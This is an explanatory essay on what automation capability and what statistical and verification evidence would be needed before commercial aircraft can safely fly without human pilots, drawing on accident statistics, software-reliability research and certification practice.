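# What capability and verification are required before human pilots can safely be removed from aircraft

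## What removing the pilot means, and the argument from general intelligence

Pilotless flight means operating an aircraft with no human pilot on board. Small drones have made it common, but nearly all aircraft that carry people still have pilots, and airliners have two. Dassault and Airbus are pursuing designs that would let a single pilot fly a commercial aircraft, Ambrosi (2024) warned in *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you* on behalf of the Air Line Pilots Association, the union he leads.

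The dispute over such plans is about what a machine must be able to do before it can replace a pilot, and how anyone could establish beforehand that it is reliable enough. Opponents argue that emergencies arise which nobody foresaw, so only a machine with a general ability to reason could take over. Supporters see flying as mostly following rules, and think a simpler machine with a planned fallback for emergencies would be enough, partly because engineers could check it.

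### What an autopilot leaves to the crew

An autopilot keeps an aircraft on a chosen heading, altitude and speed, or on a route that the crew has entered. Sensors measure how far the aircraft is from its intended state, a computer moves the controls to correct the difference, and the cycle repeats many times a second. As early as 1947, a C-53 transport crossed the Atlantic under its autopilot, including take-off and landing (National Research Council, *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation*, 2014). A machine does this job better than a person over a long flight. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) cites vigilance research in which people struggle to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

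Holding an aircraft steady is only part of a pilot's work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 25* (2011) lists six functions that the American regulator considers when it decides how many flight crew an airliner needs: flight path control, collision avoidance, navigation, communications, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and command decisions. The list was the same in June 2026. An autopilot covers flight path control and, once somebody has entered a route, much of the navigation. The crew handles the rest, which includes talking to air traffic control, judging whether to go around a storm, dealing with equipment that fails, and deciding whether to divert. According to the magazine *Vertical*, most airliners still cannot land safely without help from a pilot on board, however much of the flight the autopilot handles.

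Two pilots divide this work. According to the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), one flies while the other watches the instruments and the flying pilot, manages the checklists and handles the radio. Some of what they do for each other is not in any list of functions. In a conference speech reported in *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* (Communications of the ACM), computer scientist Sami Makaleinen mentions calming a colleague under stress, asking whether the other person heard an odd noise, and directing the cabin crew's response to a disruptive passenger. He thinks planners have not taken these tasks into account. Cummings, Stimpson and Clamann found a similar gap nine years earlier in *Functional requirements for onboard intelligent automation in single pilot operations* (2016). Research on single-pilot airliners had not examined which of a co-pilot's functions the automation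 would have to take over, so they asked airline pilots.

### The stages of removal

"Removing the pilot" can mean any of several arrangements, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

| Arrangement | Who can step in when the automation fails | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots on board | Either pilot, at once | Nothing; this is the standard for comparison |
| One pilot at the controls | That pilot; a resting colleague after a delay, or nobody | Illness, fatigue, and mistakes that no colleague catches |
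| Remote pilot | A person on the ground, while the data link holds | What the aircraft does alone when the link fails |
| One remote supervisor for several aircraft | A person on the ground who may be busy with another aircraft | How long each aircraft can cope unaided |
| No human in command | Nobody | Whether the machine needs general intelligence |

Reduced-crew operations, in which one pilot is at the controls, have a mild form and a strong form. In the mild form, two pilots fly the take-off and landing together, and one rests during the cruise. In the strong form, a single pilot flies the airliner from gate to gate. (*Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, uses "reduced crew" only for flights with more than one pilot on board.) *Single-pilot airline operations* describes two approaches that designers are following for the strong form. One adapts methods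 from uncrewed and military aircraft, and the other relies on a high degree of automation on board. Regulators ask that any such operation be at least as safe as the one it replaces, a standard called an equivalent level of safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in June 2025 that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate this even for the mild form.

Developers of smaller aircraft aim to replace the pilot on board with a remote one. In October 2026, CzechCrunch's *Autonomní letectví zažívá boom* reported that Reliable Robotics, an American start-up, planned to sell an advanced autopilot first, with the pilot still in the cockpit, and that moving the pilot to a control centre on the ground was at least three years away. Joby Aviation had just flown a converted Cessna Caravan 3,199 miles across the United States without control inputs from the safety pilot on board, according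 to Ryan's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (2026). Case's *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight* reports that a pilot on the ground stayed in charge throughout and spoke to air traffic control.

A flight is properly called autonomous when the aircraft's own systems handle all of it, including abnormal events, with little or no human intervention. The United Nations' aviation agency once defined an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow" a pilot to intervene. The National Research Council thought this wording unfortunate, because designers let operators intervene whenever they are in contact with the aircraft. It proposed changing "does not allow" to "does not require".

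Much of the evidence each side cites comes from a different crew arrangement than the one it is arguing about. Ambrosi's examples are both crews of two: the FedEx pilots who avoided another airliner in fog over Austin in 2023, and the Alaska Airlines pilots who landed after a door plug blew out in 2024. If his reading of those events is right, they support keeping a second pilot, but they don't establish how intelligent a machine would have to be to replace both. Joby's flight is limited evidence for the other side, because a human was in command throughout and a second one sat in the cockpit.

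The arrangements also overlap when something goes wrong. If the only pilot on board collapses, the aircraft has no human in command unless someone on the ground can take over. The same is true if a remote pilot loses the data link. So an aircraft with one pilot already needs a machine that can finish the flight alone. That machine would have to handle an unforeseen emergency alone only if the emergency and the pilot's collapse happened on the same flight, which would be very rare if the two were independent. Smoke or a loss of cabin pressure can cause both, but the demands on the machine are still far lower than on an aircraft that must handle every emergency by itself.

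### The argument from general intelligence

The argument contrasts rule-based automation with general intelligence. Rule-based automation is software that responds to each situation as engineers specified in advance. General intelligence here means the ability to reason out a workable response to a situation that neither rules nor training covered. Writers on aviation often use the term more broadly. Vertical equates it with a human's ability "to use reason, logic, and comprehend meaning". The narrower sense suits the argument better, since a machine could work out how to land a damaged aircraft and still be very bad at most of what people do. A learned component, usually a neural network, falls between the two. Its behaviour comes from training on data, and it does one task, such as spotting a runway in a camera image.

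With those terms the case runs as follows:

1. Emergencies occur that no rule foresaw.
2. Only general intelligence resolves them.
3. Pilots usually do resolve them.
4. So whatever replaces pilots needs general intelligence.

Few people would deny the first premise. Tanja Harter, president of the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union, told Communications of the ACM that whatever can go wrong on a flight will: "Murphy is a frequent flyer." Vertical says designers should plan for every scenario but grants that they cannot. Its example is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which a car failed to detect a truck crossing its path. Tesla drivers had by then covered more than 47 million miles on the company's driver-assistance system. Aviation engineers foresee bird strikes, engine fires and failed sensors, but they cannot list every combination of such events with every place, altitude and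 state of the aircraft. The open question is how often a combination arises that no written procedure fits. To estimate that, one could sort incident reports by whether a procedure applied and compare the counts with the number of flights.

The premise that pilots usually succeed is hard to assess because the familiar cases are biased in both directions. Celebrated rescues overstate the success rate, while accident records understate it because crews may fix problems without leaving any record. In FLYING Magazine's *Pilotless*, columnist Peter Garrison believes that crews have doomed several flights for each one they rescued, but he cites only two crashes and gives no count. Settling the question would take records of ordinary flights as well as accident files, and simulator trials in which every crew faces the same unexpected problem.

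### Where rules run out

The claim that general intelligence is necessary needs an account of what people do when they have no rule to follow. The standard account comes from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, who in 1983 divided skilled work into three levels. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised movement that needs no conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour is recognising a familiar situation and applying a stored procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when the situation is unfamiliar and no procedure exists. The person then has to state the goal, picture how the system works inside, and test possible plans against that picture before acting.

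Rasmussen thought the step up to knowledge-based behaviour was hard because people have to use instrument readings differently. Someone following rules treats a reading as a cue for selecting a procedure. They cannot use such cues to work out a new rule or predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators kept searching for a procedure that nobody had written. One of them told Congress, "So we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by."

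Cummings related the levels to uncertainty, which rises from skill to knowledge, and added a fourth level, expertise, at the top. In her sense, expertise comes from using knowledge under very different conditions, so a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. She treats the levels as a continuum.

An engine failure shows what each level involves. When an airliner loses one engine, uneven thrust swings the nose towards the dead engine, and the pilot must hold the aircraft straight and keep its speed up. This is skill-based work, which Cummings rates the best candidate for automation as long as the sensors are reliable. The pilot must also respond to a warning light by identifying the failure, finding the right checklist and working through it, which is rule-based work. Software would run the checklist more consistently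 than any human, but it might choose the wrong one, because one warning sound can stand for several failures and a serious engine failure often disturbs several systems together.

Suppose the other engine stops too, at low altitude over a city. The crew must compare the places where a gliding aircraft could come down, and no checklist contains that comparison. Cummings uses the 2009 landing on the Hudson River as her example of knowledge-based behaviour, and notes that the Airbus's flight controls handled the trim and glide speed while the captain chose the river. Expertise is needed when the information itself is bad. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 exploded and the debris cut hundreds of cables. According to Communications of the ACM, the crew then had to disregard automated advice that made no sense or was plainly dangerous.

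So rules cover the checklist but not the choice of a landing place. But engineers can extend them to more decisions. A computer can calculate faster than a pilot whether a gliding aircraft can reach a given runway. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, already finds a suitable airport, sets up an approach and lands. Rasmussen himself allowed that a rule may begin as somebody's conscious problem-solving, so a solution that one pilot improvises can later become a procedure. The cases that remain hard to cover with rules are those in which the software has the wrong information about the aircraft and nobody thought to write a rule for detecting the error.

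In 2014, Cummings judged knowledge-based reasoning and expertise to be beyond computers "for now". Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, reached a similar conclusion about machine learning, which could learn patterns from data but could not use expectation and context to fill in what the data lacked. Both judgements were about the technology of their time, and her later evidence came mainly from computer vision. Only tests of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can settle what they could do in a cockpit.

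Human rescues may also involve less reasoning than the argument assumes. Experts often recognise a pattern and act on it without comparing options. *Pilot decision-making during a dual engine failure on take-off*, which is based on interviews with eight experienced airline pilots, presents three models of decision-making, one of which centres on this kind of recognition. Learned components also recognise patterns. If most rescues work this way, general intelligence would be needed less often than the premise claims, though it would still be needed in an emergency unlike anything in the pilot's experience.

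### The dilemma

The argument becomes a dilemma if we add the premise that nobody can prove the reliability of a system general enough to improvise. If that is true, engineers must choose between a machine they can verify, which will fail in an unforeseen emergency, and one that might cope but that no regulator should approve.

The National Research Council's report compares the typical traits of advanced automation with those of advanced autonomy. Autonomy is usually robust to unanticipated situations, while automation has only limited robustness to them. An autonomous system's behaviour also usually comes from experience rather than design, and usually varies even when the input is the same. Those last two traits undermine testing, because a test is informative about later flights only if the system will behave the same way on them. The council warned that there are "no absolutes" in its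 comparison, and engineers can avoid the variation by freezing a neural network after training, so that the same input gives the same output. Inputs that differ slightly from anything in the tests are a harder problem. Cummings (2021) describes an experiment in which four small stickers on a stop sign led a vision system to read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

Some versions of the premise claim too much. AVweb's *Can A Computer Think Like A Pilot?* reports that Jerry Gregoire, founder of the flight-simulator company Redbird, cited Alan Turing's halting problem in arguing that computers will never replace pilots. Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Engineers can still prove that particular programs stop, and they can write flight software in a restricted style that makes such proofs practical. Turing's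 result therefore gives no reason to distrust rule-based automation.

Pilots are a harder problem for the premise, because they improvise and nobody has proved them reliable in the engineer's sense either. Authorities license them on the basis of examinations, supervised practice and experience. One reason not to license a machine in the same way is that pilots make their mistakes individually. Vertical notes that a single correction to an autonomous system could reach every aircraft that uses it, but an unnoticed flaw would reach them all too. This justifies demanding stronger evidence for a machine than for any individual pilot, but it does not show that such evidence is impossible to get. That depends on what verification methods can establish about learned components and about larger systems.

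### The rival position

The opposing view is that a machine doesn't have to match pilots in every emergency, because safety is a rate over all flights. Pilots save some flights, but they also crash others that had nothing wrong with them. A machine can fail to save some flights that a pilot would have saved and still be as safe overall, if it avoids enough of the crashes that pilots cause.

A little algebra makes the condition exact. For each kind of emergency $i$, let $f_i$ be how many occur per million flights, $h_i$ the share that human crews bring to a safe end, and $m_i$ the share that the machine would. Let $c_h$ be the accidents per million flights that crews cause on sound aircraft, and $c_m$ the accidents that the machine would cause on them. The machine is at least as safe as the crew when

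$$\sum_i f_i\,(h_i - m_i) \;\le\; c_h - c_m.$$

The left side counts the rescues lost, and the right side counts the self-inflicted accidents avoided. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten emergencies that no rule covers occur over many flights, and that crews would save eight of those flights and the machine two. The machine then loses six flights that crews would have saved. It still breaks even if it causes six fewer accidents on sound aircraft than crews do, and it doesn't need general intelligence to do that.

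The other half of the position is a fixed fallback, which is to land at the nearest suitable airport. A machine that cannot diagnose a fault may still be able to do this, and for many faults the diagnosis can wait until the aircraft is on the ground. This directly challenges the second premise, because landing may end an emergency that the machine never diagnosed. AVweb's columnist writes that "flying an airplane doesn't take exceptional intelligence" and says of a fully automatic flight that the manufacturer Diamond made in a small twin-engined aircraft: "No serious AI there; just careful programming." The emphasis on rules also has support from inside the profession. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the Brittleness Problem*, credits the strong safety record of recent decades to standards built on compliance and reproducibility, which are strengths of rule-based automation, but insists that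 pilots need adaptive responses as well.

An automatic landing can serve as a fallback only if the aircraft is still controllable, its sensors are working, and a runway is within reach. A light aircraft over flat farmland will usually meet these conditions. An airliner in mid-ocean may be hours from a runway, and an explosion can damage both the controls and the sensors that the fallback needs. The way to test the fallback is to review past emergencies, including routine ones, and count those in which an immediate automatic landing would have been enough.

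Garrison reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He agrees with the pilots that fixed rules are sure to miss "some overlooked eventuality", so he would instead train a neural network on thousands of simulated emergencies, repeating each one many times. This would extend the machine's competence well beyond a list of rules. But a simulator contains only the failures and combinations that its builders included or allowed to arise by chance, so the training can miss an eventuality as easily as the rules can. Whether the network can handle that eventuality then depends on how well its training generalizes to new cases.

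The unions are not persuaded. Ambrosi calls an autopilot "simply a tool designed to assist pilots", and AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In* reports that after his re-election in 2026 his union said it would continue to oppose single-pilot airliners. His objection that technology fails even on new aircraft concerns $c_m$, the accidents that the machine itself would cause. Accident investigators can use decades of flights to estimate how often crews crash sound aircraft. A new machine has no such record, and if it is good enough to carry passengers, its fatal errors will be so rare that even a long test programme may not include one.

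## The safety target and the limits of testing

How long a test programme has to run depends on how safe airline flying already is. Three organisations publish annual worldwide accident figures, and their counts differ. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, counted 85 accidents on about 38 million flights, but only four were fatal. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents on 33.1 million flights, three of them fatal.

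| Source | Flights counted | Accidents per million flights | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | Commercial passenger and cargo flights, jets and turboprops | 1.32 | 0.21 |
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial flights, jets and turboprops | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| Boeing | Large jets, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Different definitions explain much of the gap. ICAO includes accidents in which turbulence seriously injures someone, while IATA counts only those involving a death or major structural damage. IATA includes charter and cargo flights, and two of the three fatal accidents in Boeing's count were charter cargo flights. Boeing left out the worst accident of the year, Air India Flight 171, because the group that sorts accidents by type still classified it as "unknown or undetermined". Adding it brings Boeing's fatal accident rate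 to 0.12.

A single year is a small sample. IATA's five-year average has improved to one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, from one per 3.5 million a decade earlier, so the record that a pilotless aircraft has to match keeps rising. Accident rates also vary between airlines. In 2025, IATA's members had 0.72 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 3.09, so the same pilotless aircraft could improve safety at one airline and reduce it at another.

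Engineers usually state their targets per flight hour. Boeing's jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, so four fatal accidents come to about one per 20 million hours. The rate for 2016 to 2025 is similar. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in that period, over roughly 650 million hours, or one per 21 million. The estimate of hours comes from Boeing's running total since 1959, which rose from 1.26 billion at the end of 2014, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, to 1.97 billion at the end of 2025, less about 57 million hours for 2015. The present rate for large jets is therefore about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ fatal accidents per hour from all causes.

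### Where one in a billion comes from

People arguing about flight software usually cite a much smaller number, one in a billion, which is the limit on the probability of each catastrophic failure condition. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. It is catastrophic if it makes it impossible to continue the flight and land safely.

Regulators worked the number out backwards from the accident record of an earlier period, when airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10 percent of those. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older advisory text from European regulators, therefore set a ceiling for new designs of one serious accident per ten million hours from all system failures together. The trouble, as *AMJ25.1309 Change15* acknowledges, is that nobody can check such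 a ceiling until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft. So the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions of the worst kind, and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same calculation. It adds that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency planned to apply the limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft are among the more likely candidates for flying without a pilot.

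The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each such failure condition, though people often quote it as the safety level of the whole aircraft. An aircraft with 100 of these conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a serious accident from system failures every ten million hours. That is twice as often as large jets now have fatal accidents from all causes, including pilot error. The comparison is rough because a serious accident need not be fatal. Boeing counts 81 jets destroyed or written off from 2016 to 2025, about one per eight million hours. A manufacturer could meet the limit on every failure condition and still build a pilotless aircraft that is less safe than today's airliners.

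The derivation also assumes a crew. The one-tenth share for systems made sense when pilots navigated, communicated and made decisions. Without pilots, systems would do those jobs, and their errors would count as system faults. The number of catastrophic failure conditions would probably also rise, because losing a function that a pilot could once have taken over may now be fatal. Some accidents would involve no failure in the engineering sense, since a program could pick a poor field for a forced landing while working as specified.

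### Accidents prevented and accidents caused

An equivalent level of safety is a requirement on the whole aircraft, so the rescues lost and the crashes avoided both count:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_0 - C + P + S.$$

$R_0$ is the present accident rate, and $C$ is the rate of accidents that pilots cause. $P$ is the rate of accidents that pilots now prevent but the new system would not prevent, and $S$ is the rate of accidents that the new system's own errors would cause.

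Large jets have about 50 fatal accidents per billion hours. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose crews cause 30 of those accidents but also prevent 400 others per billion hours. A machine that could prevent 95 percent of those 400 would fail to prevent 20. The new rate would be 50 − 30 + 20 + $S$, or 40 + $S$, where $S$ is the number of accidents per billion hours that the machine causes on sound aircraft. The machine is therefore at least as safe as the crews if $S$ is no more than ten. If it can prevent only 90 percent, it fails to prevent 40, and the new rate is 60 even if $S$ is zero.

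How capable the machine must be depends heavily on the number of rescues. If crews cause 30 accidents, a machine that causes none can fail at no more than 30 of the rescues crews now make and still be as safe as they are. It must therefore handle at least 92.5 percent of those emergencies if there are 400, and 99.25 percent if there are 4,000. $P$ is also harder to estimate than $C$, because it depends on flights that end normally.

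Each side tends to argue from a single term. The share of accidents that investigators attribute to pilot error is evidence only about $C$. Ambrosi's cases, the avoided collision at Austin and the Alaska Airlines landing, are evidence about $P$, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate. A test programme is supposed to measure $S$, which in the example has to be below ten per billion hours, or $10^{-8}$ per hour.

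### How long a test would take

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A tester who has seen no failure in $T$ hours can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

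*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the same multiple of 3 in its tables, and 4.6 for 99 percent confidence.

| Rate to establish, per hour | Where the rate comes from | Failure-free hours needed | 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | Limit for one catastrophic failure condition | 3 billion | 340 years |
| $10^{-8}$ | The machine's own errors, in the invented example | 300 million | 34 years |
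| $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | Present fatal accident rate of large jets | 60 million | 7 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | Older ceiling for all system failures together | 30 million | 3.4 years |

Three billion hours is 1.5 times all the flight hours Boeing has counted since 1959, and no test programme will come near it. Thirty million hours is conceivable, but 1,000 aircraft would need nearly 12 years to fly that much at the 2025 average for the world's 30,660 large jets, which was about 2,550 hours per aircraft.

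Even these times are optimistic, because a safe aircraft can easily fail the test. A pilotless aircraft as safe as today's jets would have, on average, three fatal accidents in 60 million hours, and a 5 percent chance of having none. To have even odds of passing, its actual accident rate would have to be less than a quarter of the rate it was trying to establish. After one accident, the flight hours needed for the same confidence rise from 3 divided by the target rate to about 4.7 divided by that rate, provided that nobody changes the design in response.

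NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour, and calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure.

| Copies on test at once | Expected wait for one failure |
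|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. Computing has become far cheaper since, and a developer could now put a flight program through 3 billion simulated hours in a year with about 340,000 computers running in real time, though this would be expensive. The result would hold for the simulated world, so its value would depend on how closely that world resembles the real one. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, thought engineers could already simulate the working conditions of flight-control software accurately. A machine pilot also has to deal with air traffic controllers, weather and damage, which are all harder to model than the inputs to a control loop. Somebody or something must also judge whether each response was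 correct, which Butler and Finelli expected to take longer than running the program.

The formula depends on conditions that are easy to break. Ladkin and Littlewood ask an assessor to establish that failures follow the random process that the formula describes, that the testers detect every failure, and that future inputs will have the same distribution as the test inputs, not just a similar one. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. If earlier users never sent that combination, the operating log will show no failures, but a new customer whose equipment occasionally sends it will see the software fail.

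In another case, a developer told assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Such interference is now common in airspace. According to IATA, reports of jamming rose 67 percent from 2023 to 2025, and reports of spoofing, in which a transmitter sends false position signals, rose 193 percent. Test hours flown in 2023 are therefore weaker evidence of how a system would perform in 2025 than their number suggests, even on the same routes.

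### Extrapolation and backup programs

Extrapolating from faults found during debugging still appears to require impractically long testing. In this method, engineers fix each fault as it appears and use a statistical model to project further improvement. Butler and Finelli applied it to data from six experimental programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after one fix to under 0.1 percent after six. On that trend, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running. Estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

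Littlewood explains that the returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures turn up early. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In records from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. One such fault hardly matters, but a large program may contain many, and a fleet of thousands of aircraft accumulates 5,000 years of flying fairly quickly.

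Duplication works well against broken hardware, so another idea is to apply it to software. Separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, and a voter passes on the majority answer. The benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one execution in a million. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about three executions in a trillion, so a program that runs once a second has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be as high as 1 percent.

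In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. According to Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and a version failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs on average. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 percent confidence level. Other researchers disputed the credibility of such experiments, but later experiments had similar results.

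Part of the reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. A subtler reason, as Littlewood explains, is that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a version from a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. The probability that two versions both fail is then

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

and independence gives only the first term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of inputs are hard, that half of all versions fail on each of them, and that no version fails on anything else. Each version then fails on 1 percent of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.5 percent, which is fifty times what independence predicts.

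The inputs that are hard for a machine pilot include emergencies that nobody foresaw. If the specification has no response to an emergency, every team that works from it will probably omit one too. Using software versions written by different teams protects much better against one team's mistake than against a gap that all the teams share.

Testers also cannot easily measure how often versions fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely turn up no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would rate the system hundreds of times more reliable than it was. Littlewood accepts that separate versions improve reliability somewhat. But without the same long test, nobody can establish how much they improve it in a particular case.

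### Evidence from outside the test

So far the only evidence has been hours without a failure. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor start from a belief about the failure rate and revise it as the hours accumulate. In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this approach to ask what a clean record is worth to somebody who starts with almost no opinion. Their answer was that a system which has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has about a 50:50 chance of running for another $t_0$. If the assessor treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is

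$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

which is one half when $t$ equals $t_0$. On this basis, a thousand clean hours give a 99 percent chance of surviving the next ten. That would be respectable for many products and terrible for an airliner.

An assessor with good reasons for confidence at the start needs far fewer hours. Ladkin and Littlewood mention research that combines a clean operating record with evidence that a program has no faults at all. The approach is known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that can be defended, such as a probability $q$ that the program will never fail, and assumes the worst about everything else. The worst case is a faulty program with a failure rate of about one in $T$ hours, where $T$ is the length of the clean run. A much higher rate would probably have shown up already, and a much lower one would do less harm. The chance of failure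 in the next hour is then at most

$$\frac{1-q}{q\,e\,T}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

With $q$ at 90 percent, 41 million clean hours bring this down to one in a billion. With $q$ at 99 percent, 3.7 million hours are enough, which 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop would log in five months. The assessor with no opinion needs a billion. (These are averages over the assessor's uncertainty, so they are weaker claims than a 95 percent bound.)

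The weak point is the source of $q$. An assessor who is already 95 percent sure that a program is perfect has 95 percent confidence in any target before the first test flight, so that confidence comes mostly from evidence other than testing. One possible source is development assurance, which is evidence that engineers specified, built and checked the software with suitable rigour. Littlewood agrees that good practice is necessary but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Few people had measured how reliable the products of a given process turned out to be, and an average over past projects would still leave doubt about the next one. Mathematical proof is a stronger source, but proofs contain mistakes, and a program can satisfy a specification that omits something important. The argument from general intelligence is largely about such omissions.

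This approach also favours rule-based automation. An assessor might believe that a short program with a clear specification has no faults, but nobody would believe this of a neural network that recognises runways, since everyone expects it to misread an image occasionally. For such a network, $q$ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless.

Littlewood suggests keeping a complex main system and claiming perfection only for its backup. His example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and the backup is a much simpler hard-wired system. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that the backup has any flaw, both fail together on at most about one demand in a million. Nobody would have to test the pair to that level. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the presence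 of a flaw in the backup is independent of how often the main system fails, which Littlewood finds easier to accept than the assumption that two programs fail independently.

On an aircraft, the backup could be a runtime monitor, a simple verified program that switches to a safe action when the complex program nears a limit. The reactor analogy is imperfect because a protection system can make a reactor safer by shutting it down, while an aircraft still needs somewhere to land. Without a runway in reach, even a flawless monitor may have no safe action to select.

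Sizewell also shows how assessors combine evidence in practice. The original requirement for the main system was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. After static analysis of the code, extensive testing and a review of how the software was produced, the expert consensus was that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. That was enough, because a reassessment of the rest of the plant showed that it could tolerate the higher failure rate. An aircraft manufacturer might similarly be able to justify a less demanding target by limiting where and when an aircraft flies without a pilot.

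### Building confidence in service

The usual response to the limits of testing is staged deployment. An operator begins with flights where a crash would harm few people, such as cargo flights over unpopulated areas, and moves on to riskier ones as its safety record grows. This limits the harm done while evidence is scarce, but it doesn't produce the evidence any faster.

Suppose a fleet has flown a million hours without a catastrophic failure, there is no other evidence about its safety, and the operator doubles the total hours at each stage. Ten doublings would bring the total to about a billion hours, and by Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, the chance of getting there without a catastrophic failure is about one in a thousand. A regulator who approves such a plan must therefore have other favourable evidence or be willing to accept some accidents along the way. Accepting accidents may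 be reasonable for cargo drones over desert but is hard to imagine for airliners.

Keeping a pilot on board at first makes the early stages more informative. Reliable Robotics plans to sell its autopilot this way. Each time the pilot has to take over, the developer learns of a failure without anyone dying, and a trial of modest size will reveal failures that occur once in 100,000 hours. But the pilot has to catch the failures that matter, and somebody has to distinguish necessary takeovers from merely cautious ones. The test conditions also have to resemble those of the next stage. A clean record on cargo routes over flat country is weak evidence that the autopilot can safely fly passengers into a busy airport in winter, where it will receive different inputs.

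A design's service record does eventually settle the question. Littlewood points out that the records of several modern airliners support the claims engineers made before the aircraft entered service. He contrasts them with the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed even though its engineers were no less competent. The successes show that very reliable software is possible and that expert judgement can be right about it, but they don't give a regulator a way to tell, before a new design carries passengers, whether its software will be as reliable.

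Software also changes, and a service record applies only to the version that produced it. A correction can introduce a new fault, and the earlier record doesn't limit how bad that fault might be. Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat the corrected program as new and count only the failure-free hours since the last fix. Under that rule, 1,000 aircraft that fly nonstop and receive new software every six months never log more than 4.4 million hours on one version. Six months without a failure would support a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about $7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, some 14 times the present fatal accident rate of large jets.

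A developer can ask for credit for hours accumulated before a software change by arguing that the change leaves the rest of the program as it was. This argument may be convincing for rule-based automation, because engineers can often trace which parts of the code a change could affect. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to almost any input, including those it used to handle correctly, so the earlier hours are much weaker evidence. If those hours no longer count, operators who correct a fault found in service lose their record, and no regulator would let them keep flying with a known dangerous fault to preserve it.

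## How conventional flight software is approved

Regulators routinely approve new flight software that nobody has tested for long enough to measure its failure rate. Rather than require that measurement, they regulate how engineers develop the software. The more harm a mistake could do, the more checking the developer must carry out and document. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, accepts this because exhaustive testing, the traditional way to find errors, stops working as systems grow. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that such testing may still suit simple equipment, but that engineers may be unable even to list all the states of a complex system that need testing.

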